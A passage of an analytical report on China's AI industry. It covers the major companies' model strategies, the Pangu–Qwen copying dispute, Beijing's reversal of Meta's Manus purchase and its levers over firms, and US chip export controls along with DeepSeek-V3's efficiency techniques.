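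ByteDance's Seed research group builds the models behind Doubao. It has about 1,000 researchers and engineers under Wu Yonghui, whom the company hired from Google DeepMind in 2025. IT之家's *消息称字节跳动发力智能体赛道，计划推出类似Meta Muse的AI助手* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg report, adds that Seed's staff get better share incentives than other employees. The group also works on robots and virtual reality, and set up its own safety department in October.

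ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, gave up his management posts in 2021 but now spends much of his time on AI strategy. At a staff meeting in the autumn of 2026, he said ByteDance could compete with OpenAI and Anthropic but would not catch up before 2029 or 2030. He was most worried about data. According to IT之家, he said Seed's pre-training dataset was several orders of magnitude smaller than those of the top US labs. The Shanghai news site The Paper, which had its own sources, confirmed the dates but reported only that the dataset was smaller.

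The milder version is more plausible. Huawei trained its newest model on about 34 trillion tokens. If Seed used a similar amount, a dataset even a hundred times larger would contain 3,400 trillion tokens, far more than any developer has reported using.

Zhang also told the team not to rely on distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers. Distillation is an easy way to raise benchmark scores, and The Paper reports that he compared it unfavourably with patient work. His instruction may partly explain why Seed's language models trail. When the group released Seed 2.1 in June, it admitted that the model could still improve on the hardest open-ended tasks and on frontier research problems.

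ByteDance's next model will be much bigger. TechNode's *ByteDance reorganizes Seed foundation-model team amid reported 5 trillion-parameter model plans* (2026) gives a size of 5 trillion parameters, while the Financial Times reported up to 10 trillion. ByteDance plans to invest up to $70 billion (about 468 billion yuan), but the report gives no period for this sum, so it is hard to compare with Alibaba's 380 billion yuan over three years.

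ByteDance keeps its flagship models closed. It has less to gain from releasing weights than DeepSeek or Moonshot did, because it can advertise Doubao in its own apps. In August 2025, however, its Seed group released Seed-OSS, a language model with 36 billion parameters, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. IT之家's statement that Seed has not opened any weights to developers is therefore too strong.

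ByteDance is also private, so it publishes no quarterly accounts and has no daily share price. This makes it easier for Zhang to ask for several years of spending before the results arrive. ByteDance says that international investors own about 60% of the company, its founders about 20% and its employees about 20%, and that a state-backed fund owns 1% of one Beijing subsidiary.

### Tencent's second attempt

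Tencent owns WeChat, the messaging app that almost everyone in China uses, and is one of the world's largest games companies. It launched its first Hunyuan chatbot in September 2023, but the model got much less attention from developers than Qwen or DeepSeek did.

In December 2025 Tencent appointed Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher, as chief AI scientist and put him in charge of its language models and the computing systems that train them. Yao was the lead author of ReAct, a 2022 method still used in many AI agents, in which a language model alternates between reasoning and actions such as searching the web.

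Tencent's models then grew quickly, from 295 billion parameters in Hy3, released in April 2026, to 770 billion in Hy4, whose full version was released on November 4. Hy4 uses about 49 billion of its parameters for each token, according to ChinaTechNews' *Tencent Unveils Hy4 Preview* (2026). It can interpret images and operate desktop programs. Tencent (2026) promised to publish the weights and system cards within days of the launch.

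Tencent mainly wants Hy4 to do useful work in its own products. Abdullahi reports in *Tencent Launches Hy4 AI Model With Vision and Computer-Use Capabilities* that Tencent's engineers trained the model with the business units that would use it. The games division helped adapt it to game development software, and on Tencent's own test of that work it scored 19.1% higher than the August preview. In a test of 579 financial tasks, which Tencent ran with 213 people from the industry, Hy4 scored 3.04, against 2.97 for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and 2.68 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Hy4 also runs in Tencent's office assistant, its coding tool and the business version of WeChat.

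These tests suit Tencent's purpose but make the model hard to rank. Yao's team has stopped training for leaderboards. At a public Q&A on November 21, users complained that Tencent had left out results on well-known benchmarks such as GPQA Diamond. The team replied that the older benchmarks no longer separate strong models, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Hunyuan AI Aims to Develop Bigger Next-Gen Models*. The team also admitted that Hy4 often reasons for too long and said the next model would be much larger.

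The August preview came 23rd on Code Arena's web development test, an outside ranking. Tencent reports that the finished model beat GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on every task it compared and had mixed results against Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to The News' *Tencent's new Hy4 AI model Is 2.6 times bigger than Hy3*. In the same comparison, Hy4 trailed the best closed models in research mathematics and long coding projects. Tencent deliberately reduced Hy4's offensive hacking skills before release. In a Bloomberg report, Ding and Anderson connect several such steps, including this one, with the draft export rules.

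The News reports that Tencent's capital spending rose 176% from a year earlier to 52.8 billion yuan. This probably covers April to June 2026, because the growth rate implies spending of about 19.1 billion yuan a year earlier, which matches Tencent's figure for April to June 2025.

Tencent has also bought shares in many of its competitors. It invested in Zhipu, MiniMax, Moonshot and StepFun while they were private, and in both DeepSeek rounds. It holds about a third of the June partnership, which owns 7.0% of DeepSeek, and 9.6% of the autumn partnership, which owns 17.3%. Together these give Tencent roughly 4% of DeepSeek. It has no votes in the company, but it gains if DeepSeek's value rises.

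Tencent can also use its competitors' models. In February 2025 it added DeepSeek-R1 to its chatbot, Yuanbao, which had been far behind ByteDance's Doubao. Within weeks, Yuanbao briefly became the most downloaded free iPhone app in China. Because Tencent can reach so many users, having a weak model of its own would hurt it less than it would hurt Moonshot or Zhipu. Building its own model, Hy4, makes Tencent less dependent on a supplier that might raise prices or launch a competing product.

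### Baidu and the argument against open models

Baidu began its Ernie series of language models in 2019 and in March 2023 became the first large Chinese technology company to present a rival to ChatGPT. Its co-founder and chief executive, Robin Li, showed recorded demonstrations instead of live ones, and Baidu's shares fell by as much as 10% during the event. That August, Ernie Bot was among the first chatbots that regulators cleared for the general public.

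Li argued for much of 2024 that businesses should choose closed models. He said open-source software improves because many programmers contribute fixes and additions that everyone receives. People who download a model's weights can adapt their own copy, but their changes are rarely incorporated into the original, so the developer still has to pay for the next version alone.

He also thought closed models would be cheaper to use. A provider that serves many customers can keep its chips busy, while a company running its own copy pays for chips that sit idle at night. A developer with a large closed model could also use it to make small ones that outperformed open models of the same size. Closed models earned money, which paid for the chips and researchers needed to stay ahead. Li concluded that open models would fall further behind.

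Much of this reasoning about costs was sound. Alibaba's and Moonshot's businesses depend on customers who find it easier to rent a model than to run one. But Li was wrong to treat free weights only as lost revenue, because they also bring in users and a reputation. DeepSeek gained both within weeks of releasing R1 in January 2025, while Baidu was still charging for the best version of Ernie.

Baidu changed course in February 2025, announcing that Ernie Bot would be free from April 1 and that it would open-source its next models. Chief executive Robin Li told investors that DeepSeek had shown how much open-sourcing models could help adoption. On June 30 Baidu released ten versions of Ernie 4.5 under the Apache 2.0 license, the largest with 424 billion parameters. But when it launched the much larger Ernie 5.0 that November, it did not release the weights.

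Baidu's newest model is Ernie 5.5 Flash Preview, from November 2026. Baidu (2026) reports that it ranks second among open-source models on Code Arena's web-development test. The company did not say in its results whether developers could already download the weights.

Baidu now needs AI revenue to make up for declining advertising. In July to September 2026, its advertising revenue fell 22% from a year earlier, to 11.9 billion yuan. Revenue from AI cloud infrastructure rose 94%, to 8.2 billion, and this increase of 4.0 billion exceeded the 3.4 billion lost in advertising. Within this segment, revenue from renting out graphics processors nearly tripled, and that business does not require Ernie to be better than other models. Revenue from AI applications was flat at 2.6 billion.

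In November Baidu opened a marketplace where customers can buy access to models from various providers, so it can earn money from AI even if customers choose another company's model. But its research spending fell 7% to 4.8 billion yuan in the quarter, and its operating profit was only 626 million yuan, which leaves it much less room to raise spending than Tencent or ByteDance.

### Huawei as chip supplier and model developer

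Huawei announced its first large Pangu language model in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. The company focused on industrial customers such as mines, railways and weather services, and had fallen behind in general-purpose models by 2025. Yu Chengdong, the executive best known for running its phone business, took charge of the models that autumn. He told Huawei's developer conference in June 2026 that the company had not done well enough and promised to make Pangu the best in the world, as 經濟通's *《華為動向》華為發布開源盤古2.0模型* (2026) reports.

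The new series consists of openPangu-2.0-Flash, which has 92 billion parameters, and openPangu-2.0-Pro, which was released on July 31 and has 505 billion, of which it uses 18 billion per token. Huawei trained Pro on its own Ascend chips. Pro trails the best models on complex software engineering, and its technical report does not compare it with other companies' models, according to 智东西's *5050亿参数！余承东开源盘古新模型，“世界第一”还有些距离* (2026).

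Yu attributed the modest size to Huawei supplying much of its computing power to other Chinese companies. Huawei earns revenue immediately from chips it sells or rents to AI developers, while keeping chips for Pangu strengthens a competitor to those customers. It still has reason to keep some, because a good model trained on Ascend advertises the hardware and provides methods that other developers can copy.

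This also explains why Huawei publishes so much. In September 2026 it released the pre-training, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning code for openPangu-2.0 (TechNode, *Huawei open-sources openPangu-2.0 pretraining, SFT and RL code*, 2026). Most Chinese developers publish only weights and the code to run them. Huawei's training code works best on Ascend, so developers who adopt it may buy the chips.

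Huawei has no outside shareholders to object if its Pangu models lose money. Its trade union committee owns about 99% of its holding company, and the founder, Ren Zhengfei, owns the rest. More than 150,000 current and former employees have "virtual shares" through the union. These pay dividends and rise in value with the company, but employees cannot sell them to outsiders and normally have to sell them back when they leave. The holders elect a commission of representatives, which chooses the board.

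Huawei calls its virtual share scheme employee ownership. Christopher Balding and Donald Clarke argued in 2019 that the shares are a profit-sharing contract, because the union is the legal owner and Chinese unions answer to higher union bodies under the party. Huawei replied that its union only holds the shares and does not run the company. Both descriptions of the contracts can be right, since staff receive the profits but lack an owner's ordinary rights.

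### The dispute over Pangu and Qwen

On June 30, 2025, Huawei released the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 72 billion parameters, and said it was trained on Ascend chips. Within days, an anonymous group called HonestAGI posted a paper on GitHub arguing that Huawei had built the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B.

The group suspected "upcycling", in which a developer copies parts of a finished model several times to make the experts of a larger model, then trains the result further. This takes much less computing than training a model from scratch, and would leave traces of the original model.

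HonestAGI looked for those traces in the attention layers, the parts of a model that relate each word to the others. Each layer contains four large tables of parameters. The group calculated the standard deviation of each table, a measure of how widely its numbers are spread, and plotted it from the first layer to the last. It assumed that further training changes the individual numbers but largely preserves the shape of the curve. The curves of Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen2.5-14B had an average correlation of 0.927, where 1 would be a perfect match. The two models also looked alike in certain optional parameters that Qwen uses and many other models omit.

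A high correlation is informative only if unrelated models score much lower. Critics applied the method to pairs of models from different companies and got values of around 0.85, so 0.927 looks much less remarkable. Models with similar designs and training recipes may develop similar curves independently.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, which developed Pangu, denied the accusation on July 5. It said that it had not built the model by further training another company's model and that the architecture included its own innovations. It acknowledged using some open-source code from other developers and said it had followed the licences. Using that code accounts for the Alibaba copyright notices that readers had found in the published files, since such notices identify who wrote the code and are not evidence about the parameters.

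A day later someone who claimed to work on Pangu published a long letter, also on GitHub. The author accused a small-model group in the laboratory of repackaging Qwen models as its own work to satisfy managers who wanted fast results. The group had allegedly made one 135-billion-parameter model by adding layers to Qwen 1.5. The author insisted that other Pangu models were genuine and complained that the staff who had honestly trained them got less credit.

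The letter has details that an outsider would have trouble inventing, but nobody has publicly verified the author's identity or the allegations. Huawei could have largely settled the matter by releasing versions of the model from early in training, which would show whether it started from random parameters. The code Huawei released in 2026 is for a later model, so it can't be used to check this.

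Qwen2.5-14B was available under the Apache 2.0 license, so Huawei was free to build on it if it gave credit. The accusation mattered because it challenged the claim that Ascend chips could train a competitive model from scratch. If the accusation is true, Pangu Pro MoE was weaker evidence of what those chips could do than Huawei's customers believed.

### Xiaomi's late entry

Xiaomi makes phones, household appliances and electric cars. It released its first MiMo reasoning model, with only 7 billion parameters, in April 2025, two years after Baidu released Ernie Bot. It then recruited Luo Fuli from DeepSeek to lead the work.

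In March 2026 an anonymous model called Hunter Alpha appeared on OpenRouter, and many developers guessed that it was DeepSeek's long-awaited V4. It was an early version of Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro, which had more than a trillion parameters. The mistake is weak evidence that the model matched DeepSeek's in quality, but it shows how much Xiaomi, a newcomer, had progressed in 11 months.

Xiaomi could move fast partly because it started late. DeepSeek and others had already published their designs and training methods, so Xiaomi did not have to repeat their failed experiments. As an established phone company, it also had profits to spend. Its record is evidence against the idea that an early start is decisive, but gives little reason to doubt the importance of money.

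### Whether money, data and distribution decided the contest

Distribution greatly influenced which chatbot Chinese consumers use, since Doubao had the support of ByteDance's own apps and Kimi did not. But Baidu's Ernie lost its early lead even though Baidu's search app still had 604 million monthly users in September 2026.

Developers are harder to reach through a popular app because they can compare models and switch with a few lines of code. In the week of November 2 to 8, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash processed 56 trillion of the 210 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, more than any other model, according to Global Times' *DeepSeek Harness reports over 1.5 million daily active users*. OpenRouter's users care about price, many are outside China, and its figures exclude queries to Doubao in ByteDance's own app. The figures still suggest that a smaller company can win customers without a large audience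 of its own.

Data has helped where it matched the task. ByteDance has an enormous collection of videos, and its video generator, Seedance, is competitive worldwide. But according to Zhang, ByteDance is short of pre-training data for its language models. Its short clips and viewing records are apparently a poor substitute for good text and code.

Money is the hardest of the three to judge. Baidu spends about 4.5 times as much on research per quarter as Zhipu, but its figure includes self-driving taxis and much else. A larger budget had also not guaranteed a better model by May 2026, when Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 led the Chinese models on Epoch AI's index although Moonshot had raised far less than Tencent spends on equipment in a quarter.

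The smaller companies have since become much richer. DeepSeek raised about 156 billion yuan in two rounds, roughly what Tencent would spend in three quarters at its recent rate. DeepSeek's need for so much capital suggests that money still matters. A few hundred million dollars was enough to get close to the frontier in 2025, but ByteDance's plans for a model of 5 to 10 trillion parameters suggest that staying there is becoming more expensive.

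The established companies have also used their money to hire people who already knew how to train a strong model. Tencent hired Yao from OpenAI, and ByteDance hired Wu from Google. Both companies, like Xiaomi, also hired researchers from DeepSeek.

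## The cancelled Manus sale and the state's means of control

In December 2025 the US company Meta bought Manus, a start-up whose Chinese founders had moved it to Singapore. Four months later the Chinese government ordered the parties to undo the sale. Morgan Lewis' *The Manus Decision* (2026) describes this as the first publicly confirmed case of China using its security review of foreign investment to unwind a cross-border AI deal.

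Manus makes an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks such as market research with little human direction. It was not a frontier developer. Sun (2026) points out in *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach* that Manus ran on US models such as Anthropic's Claude and sold subscriptions worldwide, so it depended less on the Chinese state than almost any other AI company with Chinese founders.

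### From Beijing to Meta

Manus began at Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology, which was founded in April 2022. The founder, Xiao Hong, still held 28% of the company in early 2025. A Singapore company with a similar name followed around 2023, according to Chambers' *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots*, a legal analysis of the case. Manus opened to invited users in March 2025. That spring it raised $75 million in a round led by the US venture firm Benchmark, which prompted the US Treasury to investigate.

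In mid-2025 the company moved its headquarters and core team to Singapore and laid off staff in China. By December it had 105 employees in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco, and annual recurring revenue of more than $100 million. On December 29 it announced that it was joining Meta. Neither company published the price, which press reports put at $2 billion to $2.5 billion.

China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) said on January 8, 2026 that it would work with other departments to check the deal against the rules on export control, technology trade, outbound investment, data transfer and cross-border mergers. The NDRC and the antitrust regulator also examined the deal.

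In March the NDRC summoned Xiao and his co-founder Ji Yichao to a meeting in Beijing. Officials questioned them about possible violations of the foreign investment rules and then told them they could not leave China, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing restricts Singapore-based Manus founders from leaving China*, which relays a Financial Times report. Nobody had charged them with an offence. The Wall Street Journal described the restriction as guidance rather than a formal exit ban, and MOFCOM said on April 2 that it was not aware of the matter.

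Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026) reports that on April 27 the NDRC's office for foreign investment security review prohibited the acquisition of the "Manus project" and ordered the parties to revoke the deal. The office gave no reasons.

### How Chinese law reached a Singapore company

It was not obvious that Chinese law applied to a US company's purchase of a Singaporean one, but China's Foreign Investment Law covers investment that foreigners make in China "directly or indirectly". The country's security review measures, in force since 2021, cover deals that give a foreign investor actual control of a business in important information technology or other key technologies. Officials can prohibit a deal if they find that it affects national security. If the investor has already completed the prohibited deal, the parties must restore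 the earlier situation.

Chambers suggests that officials chose the word "project" because they saw the early research in Beijing, the team and the Singapore company as one continuous business. On that reading, Manus was still within China's reach after it moved its headquarters. This is an inference, since the published decision does not explain how the law applied.

The parties could not appeal, because Article 35 of the Foreign Investment Law makes these decisions final. The United States also cited national security when it forced ByteDance to give up control of TikTok's US business, but Congress published its reasons and the Supreme Court heard the company's challenge.

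It is also unclear why Meta complied. The NDRC has no direct power over a company in California, but Manus's founders were in China and a Beijing affiliate was still registered there. Meta also earns billions of dollars a year from Chinese advertisers. Any of these could have given the Chinese government leverage, though Meta has not said which mattered.

Beijing's motives are also open to interpretation. According to The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*, a person briefed on the decision told the Financial Times that it was mainly a warning against similar deals and a way to gain leverage before a summit between Xi and Trump. *The prohibition of the Manus acquisition*, a commentary by Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to the state broadcaster, insisted that AI companies were still free to go abroad.

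### What became of Manus

On August 11 Manus told users that it was separating from Meta and would delete data that some of them had created since December 29. They had until August 23 to make copies, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). RTP's *Pequim vai levantar proibição de viagem a fundadores de empresa de IA* (2026), citing the Financial Times, described a plan for investors to buy the company back for about $2 billion. Tencent would become the largest shareholder without a majority, and Benchmark would not take part.

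Manus resumed independent operations on September 1. In October it announced that it had raised more than $500 million from investors including Tencent, IDG Capital, Boyu Capital and HongShan. *AI agent developer Manus raises $500M+ at reported $4B valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) gives a reported valuation of $4 billion, about twice what Meta reportedly paid.

In early December the company was still in Singapore, where it had just over 100 employees, and had kept its presence in Japan and San Francisco. The founders were free to travel again, according to the Singapore newspaper 联合早报's *卷入大国博弈近一年 Manus何以金蝉脱壳*. Manus is hiring in Beijing to build a product for mainland China, and Xiao has set up a new company there that he wholly owns. 聯合新聞網's *拓陸市場？Manus創始人肖弘在北京成立新公司* notes that Manus has not disclosed its new ownership structure or how it divided intellectual property with Meta.

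Beijing therefore kept Manus out of US ownership without making it move back to China. Whether the order otherwise restored the earlier situation is less clear, because Meta had months to study the product and had already built some of the technology into its own products.

### The April 2026 instruction on US capital

In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that the NDRC and other regulators had told several private technology companies to reject US investment unless the government explicitly approved it. A Reuters summary in The Indian Express names Moonshot and StepFun among those companies. ByteDance received a related instruction not to let its existing shareholders sell to US investors without clearance. The report relies on unnamed sources, and none of the three companies has confirmed it.

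The NDRC later denied part of this. "We have never required Chinese tech firms not to accept foreign investment," its spokesman Li Chao said, as quoted by Deng in *Despite blocking Meta's Manus deal, China says 'door open'*. The denial is consistent with the reported instruction, because a company that needs approval for US money can still accept money from other countries, and perhaps from the United States as well.

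This is an example of window guidance, in which a regulator informally tells companies what to do without publishing a rule. It has no legal basis of its own, but companies comply because the same regulators decide on matters they care about, such as listings and investment approvals. Regulators can introduce it within days and drop it just as quickly.

Because window guidance has no published text, a company also cannot show that an official misread the rule, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether the company obeyed. The named investors in Moonshot's May round were Chinese, which is consistent with the instruction. But US Treasury rules were already discouraging American investors, so the round does not show that the instruction had an effect.

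### Party committees and golden shares

The Communist Party's constitution requires any workplace with at least three full party members to form a party organisation. Under Article 18 of the Company Law, companies must provide the conditions this organisation needs for its activities. In a state-owned company, the party committee discusses and decides major business questions. In a private company, the party organisation's formal tasks are to promote party policy, see that the company obeys the law, and lead the trade union. It has no legal right to a board seat or a vote on business decisions.

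ByteDance has had a party committee since 2017, and the committee's secretary, Zhang Fuping, was also the company's editor-in-chief. In April 2018 regulators shut down one of ByteDance's apps, which recommended jokes and videos, for vulgar content. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, apologised publicly and promised to strengthen the party's work in the company, build "correct values" into its technology and hire thousands more content reviewers.

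Zhang's apology shows that political pressure changed how a leading AI company ran its products, but not that the party committee was responsible, since the regulators had already closed the app. A committee can still influence decisions less visibly, for example if executives belong to it and settle questions there before a board meeting. No public record shows a party committee deciding what a Chinese AI laboratory trains or releases.

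Golden shares give the state a more direct role. These are small holdings, often 1%, with special rights set out in the company's articles and its agreement with the shareholder. In April 2021 a company owned by three state bodies, including a fund backed by the CAC, bought 1% of a ByteDance unit in Beijing. The new shareholder appointed one of the unit's three directors, Wu Shugang, an official with a background in internet regulation.

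The other two directors can outvote Wu, unless the unit's articles give him a veto. The unit holds licences for ByteDance's video and news apps in China, so a state director there can monitor content closely. ByteDance says the arrangement does not affect its business outside China. Critics infer that the director has influence over the entire group, but his documented position is in a subsidiary, not the Cayman parent company.

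### Guidance funds and computing subsidies

Guidance funds are investment funds that governments set up to steer capital into chosen industries. Finance ministry rules from 2015 and later State Council guidance govern these funds, but a fund's power over a company comes from the investment contract. Zhipu's investors from four cities are the best documented example in AI. The central government's equivalent is the National AI fund, which bought a stake in DeepSeek.

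Graylin and colleagues heard in Shanghai that officials judge local leaders on jobs, growth in business and the tax base, innovation and social stability. These criteria help explain the local conditions that come with such investments, but they give a mayor little reason to care how a model works. Cities also compete, so a sought-after company can choose among several offers. In January 2025 the State Council tried to limit this competition by telling governments not to set up funds just to attract businesses.

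Cities also subsidise computing power. Shenzhen's first batch of vouchers, in March 2025, was worth nearly 200 million yuan and went to about 40 companies. Sun notes that such schemes favour Chinese chips. The Yizhuang development zone in Beijing repays 40% of computing costs on Chinese chips and 30% on others, while Hangzhou pays 30% and 20%.

These sums can matter a great deal to a small company, but much less to a frontier developer. Yizhuang pays any one company at most 20 million yuan a year. Zhipu spent 2.13 billion yuan on research in the first half of 2026. At that rate, the maximum payment would cover less than 0.5% of its annual research spending.

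### Licences

The CAC's registration of public chatbots, based on the 2023 Interim Measures, is the most widely used means of control over AI companies. By the end of 2025 the CAC had registered 748 services, and another 435 that used registered models had gone through a simpler procedure. A company that skips this step risks fines, removal from app stores or suspension.

Registration can delay developers. Baidu waited more than five months between presenting its Ernie chatbot and opening it to the general public. Sun regards registration as more intrusive than film or book censorship because officials examine the training data as well as the finished product.

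The CAC has much less leverage over a company with no Chinese users. Manus had none in 2025, so the agency had no chatbot registration to withhold. Manus's planned mainland product will make the company more dependent on Chinese officials than it was when they blocked its sale.

### Travel restrictions

Article 12 of the Exit and Entry Administration Law lets the authorities stop Chinese citizens from leaving the country if a State Council department decides that their departure could harm national security or interests. The decision does not require criminal charges or a court ruling. The Wall Street Journal's account of the Manus case suggests that the authorities can also ask people not to travel. Someone who expects a formal ban if they refuse will probably stay.

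The authorities also give informal travel advice to people who are not under investigation. In March 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that they had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. The same month, The Information reported that High-Flyer was holding the passports of some DeepSeek employees. The report doesn't establish that officials ordered this, and a company that fears losing its researchers to competitors has its own reasons to discourage travel.

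Travel restrictions only work on people who are in China. Xiao and Ji lived in Singapore, and the restrictions could be applied to them because they went to Beijing for a meeting. Founders who saw this may hesitate to accept such an invitation or to start their next company in China.

The government has since tightened its control over companies investing abroad, through provisions published on July 1, 2026. According to the Taiwanese site TechNews, the recent measures also limit the departure of skilled technology workers. A company that wants to repeat Manus's move to Singapore may now meet resistance before it leaves.

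### Security and intelligence laws

Article 7 of the 2017 National Intelligence Law requires all organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret what they learn about it. Article 14 lets the intelligence agencies request this help. Under Article 35 of the Data Security Law, companies must also cooperate when police or state security officers collect data for an investigation or to protect national security, though the officers need approval under strict procedures.

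DeepSeek tells users in its privacy policy that it stores their data in China, where the authorities can use these powers. No public document shows an intelligence agency demanding data or technical help from a Chinese AI developer. The lack of such a document is weak evidence that no agency has ever done so, because the law would oblige the company to keep the demand secret. These powers matter much less to people who run an open-weight model on their own machines.

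### Instruments or bargaining partners

People who treat Chinese AI companies as instruments of the state usually rely on an argument like this:

1. The authorities can legally demand help from any company and require it to keep the request secret.
2. A company that refuses can lose its permits or its executives' freedom to travel, and has little chance of protection from a court.
3. Executives know this, so they will comply with any demand that officials consider important.
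4. The state can therefore use a company's models, data and staff whenever it wants to.

The laws and the Manus case support the first two premises well. The third is plausible, though refusals would rarely become public. If all three hold, the conclusion is about what the state could get by asking. Officials may never have asked for anything, so the argument does not support the common inference that a company's ordinary decisions, such as which model to build or whether to publish its weights, carry out a government plan.

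The other account explains the companies' behaviour by what they need:

1. AI companies need permits, computing power, capital and customers, and the authorities control some of the supply.
2. Officials offer these on terms that favour national priorities, such as the use of Chinese chips.
3. Companies adopt those priorities because it pays, often before anyone tells them to.
4. A company with other sources of money, chips and customers will therefore follow the state's priorities less closely.

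Sun bases a version of this argument on his own theory of relations between business and the state. He distinguishes compliance, in which companies obey rules to avoid penalties, from alignment, in which they anticipate what officials want so that they can benefit. He also argues that US chip controls strengthen alignment by making companies more dependent on subsidised Chinese computing, as long as Chinese chips are good enough to train competitive models.

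Sun's account probably fits smaller companies better than frontier developers. He writes that most Chinese AI companies depend on subsidised computing and on revenue from government and state-owned customers. But MiniMax earned most of its revenue abroad in the first half of 2026, and Zhipu's growth came largely from programmers. High-Flyer's trading profits paid for DeepSeek until its first outside funding round. These companies still need permits, but the state did not buy their cooperation with computing vouchers.

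### Hard cases for both accounts

Manus is hard to explain with bargaining alone. It had foreign customers, US investors and a US model, so the fourth premise predicts that it could largely ignore the state's priorities. It did so until it tried to sell itself to Meta. Sun responds by adding coercion to his theory, describing the order as a backstop for companies that subsidies and permits cannot control. This addition lets the theory explain the case, but with it Sun concedes much of what the first account claims about the state's power.

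The same case is evidence against the view that the state runs these companies. The state was able to veto Manus's sale, but it had not been directing the company. Manus moved abroad, dismissed its Chinese staff and sold itself to a US competitor before officials intervened publicly. They then had to spend months reversing the sale, and the company ended up still in Singapore with a higher valuation.

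Graylin and colleagues reported that some start-ups resist state shareholders to protect their business abroad. This is another difficulty for the instrument account, because a company that was an instrument of the state could not refuse it on commercial grounds. The bargaining account predicts such refusals, especially from companies with good prospects abroad.

The evidence in the dispatches comes from conversations with unnamed people, and a founder speaking to a US researcher has reason to stress independence. Moonshot also accepted money from China Mobile while expanding abroad. A founder may see a minority stake held by a state-owned telecoms company as less risky than one held by a government fund, or Moonshot may have needed the money. Refusing one form of state influence also does little to remove the others. A founder who turns away a city's fund still needs the CAC's registration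 to serve the Chinese public.

The evidence on open-weight models is less clear. Lab leaders told Graylin and colleagues in July 2026 that the government was not pressing them to keep their weights private. The same month, Reuters and the Financial Times reported that officials were considering export restrictions on advanced models. The restrictions became a draft rule in October. If the lab leaders were candid, officials had let them decide whether to release their weights, a matter of national strategy, while preparing to limit that choice.

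The bargaining account explains more of AI companies' daily decisions, including whom they take money from and which products they build. The instrument account is more accurate about the few decisions that officials see as national security matters, above all the transfer of a company to US owners. A major concern for foreign governments and businesses is whether the Chinese authorities would secretly demand data or a hidden change to a model. The bargaining account offers them little reassurance, because a company that can negotiate over shareholders and subsidies may be unable to negotiate over such demands.

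## Training frontier models under US chip controls

Since October 2022 the US government has restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips to China, yet Chinese companies have continued to train strong models. They use chips they bought before the bans, Chinese chips, computing power rented abroad and more efficient training methods. US officials and companies also accuse some of them of using smuggled chips and copying US models.

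### The controls since October 2022

| Date | US decision | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Limits on chips that are fast at both computing and exchanging data with other chips | Nvidia can't sell China the A100 or H100, and designs the H800 with slower connections |
| October 2023 | End of the connection-speed test, and a new limit on computing speed relative to chip size | Nvidia can't sell the H800 either, and designs the weaker H20 |
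| January 2025 | "AI Diffusion Rule", with licences for exports worldwide | None in practice, because the government never enforces it |
| April to August 2025 | Licence requirement for the H20, then approval of sales | H20 sales stop, then may resume |
| December 2025 to January 2026 | Case-by-case approval of the stronger H200 | Ten Chinese companies get US approval, but the newer Blackwell and Rubin chips stay off limits |
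| November 2026 | Limits on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies anywhere | Data centres abroad need a licence for large Chinese customers |

The main limit since 2023 is a "total processing performance" of 4,800, according to Mondaq's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition Of Semiconductor Equipment* (2023). This score is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 performs about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so it scores about 16,000. The H800 computes just as fast, so it also exceeds the limit. It had been legal only because its connections were slower.

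The H200 approvals required independent testing in the United States, a 25% tariff, and a cap on shipments to China at half the number sold to US customers, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). On November 17, 2026, Nvidia announced, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping the H200 and related chips to China. It had sold $2.4 billion of these chips in China in the previous quarter, about 2% of its revenue, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*.

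### Chips bought before the bans

High-Flyer acquired its roughly 10,000 A100s before the first controls, and Chinese companies could legally buy the H800 for about a year after the controls began. DeepSeek used both chips, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the company tested its method on a smaller model with A100s before training R1 on H800s.

A chip stockpile lets a developer keep training models for a time, but it doesn't grow, and its chips become less competitive each year. Outsiders also can't easily tell how large it is. DeepSeek has acknowledged using Nvidia chips but has not said whether any were subject to export bans, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek unveils new AI model tailored for Huawei chips*.

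### How DeepSeek-V3 saved computing

DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, is the best documented example of efficient training. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes the three methods most relevant to training under chip controls.

The first is mixture of experts. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. In most layers, a routing step picks eight of 256 small networks, called experts, for each token, and one more expert processes every token. Using all 671 billion parameters would take about 18 times as much computing per token.

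The drawback of a mixture-of-experts model is that its experts sit on different chips, so data has to travel between them constantly. The 2022 controls had made the H800's connections slow, so these transfers would have taken about as long as the computing. To work around this, DeepSeek's engineers wrote software that transfers data while the chips compute, and limited each token to experts on at most four servers.

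V3 also compresses its attention memory. To generate each word, a language model uses a set of numbers for every earlier word, which it stores to avoid recalculating them. With long texts, these numbers fill a chip's memory. V3 stores a much shorter list for each word and reconstructs the full set when needed, which reduces the memory by up to 93.3%, according to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025). This helps mainly after training, because each chip can handle more conversations.

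The third method is 8-bit arithmetic. Developers usually trained models with 16-bit numbers, and halving the length can in theory double the speed. But 8 bits cover a narrow range, so one unusually large value can reduce the precision of the others. DeepSeek therefore scaled the numbers in small groups and kept the most sensitive calculations in longer formats. In trials on two smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25% of the error with 16-bit training.

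### What V3's training cost
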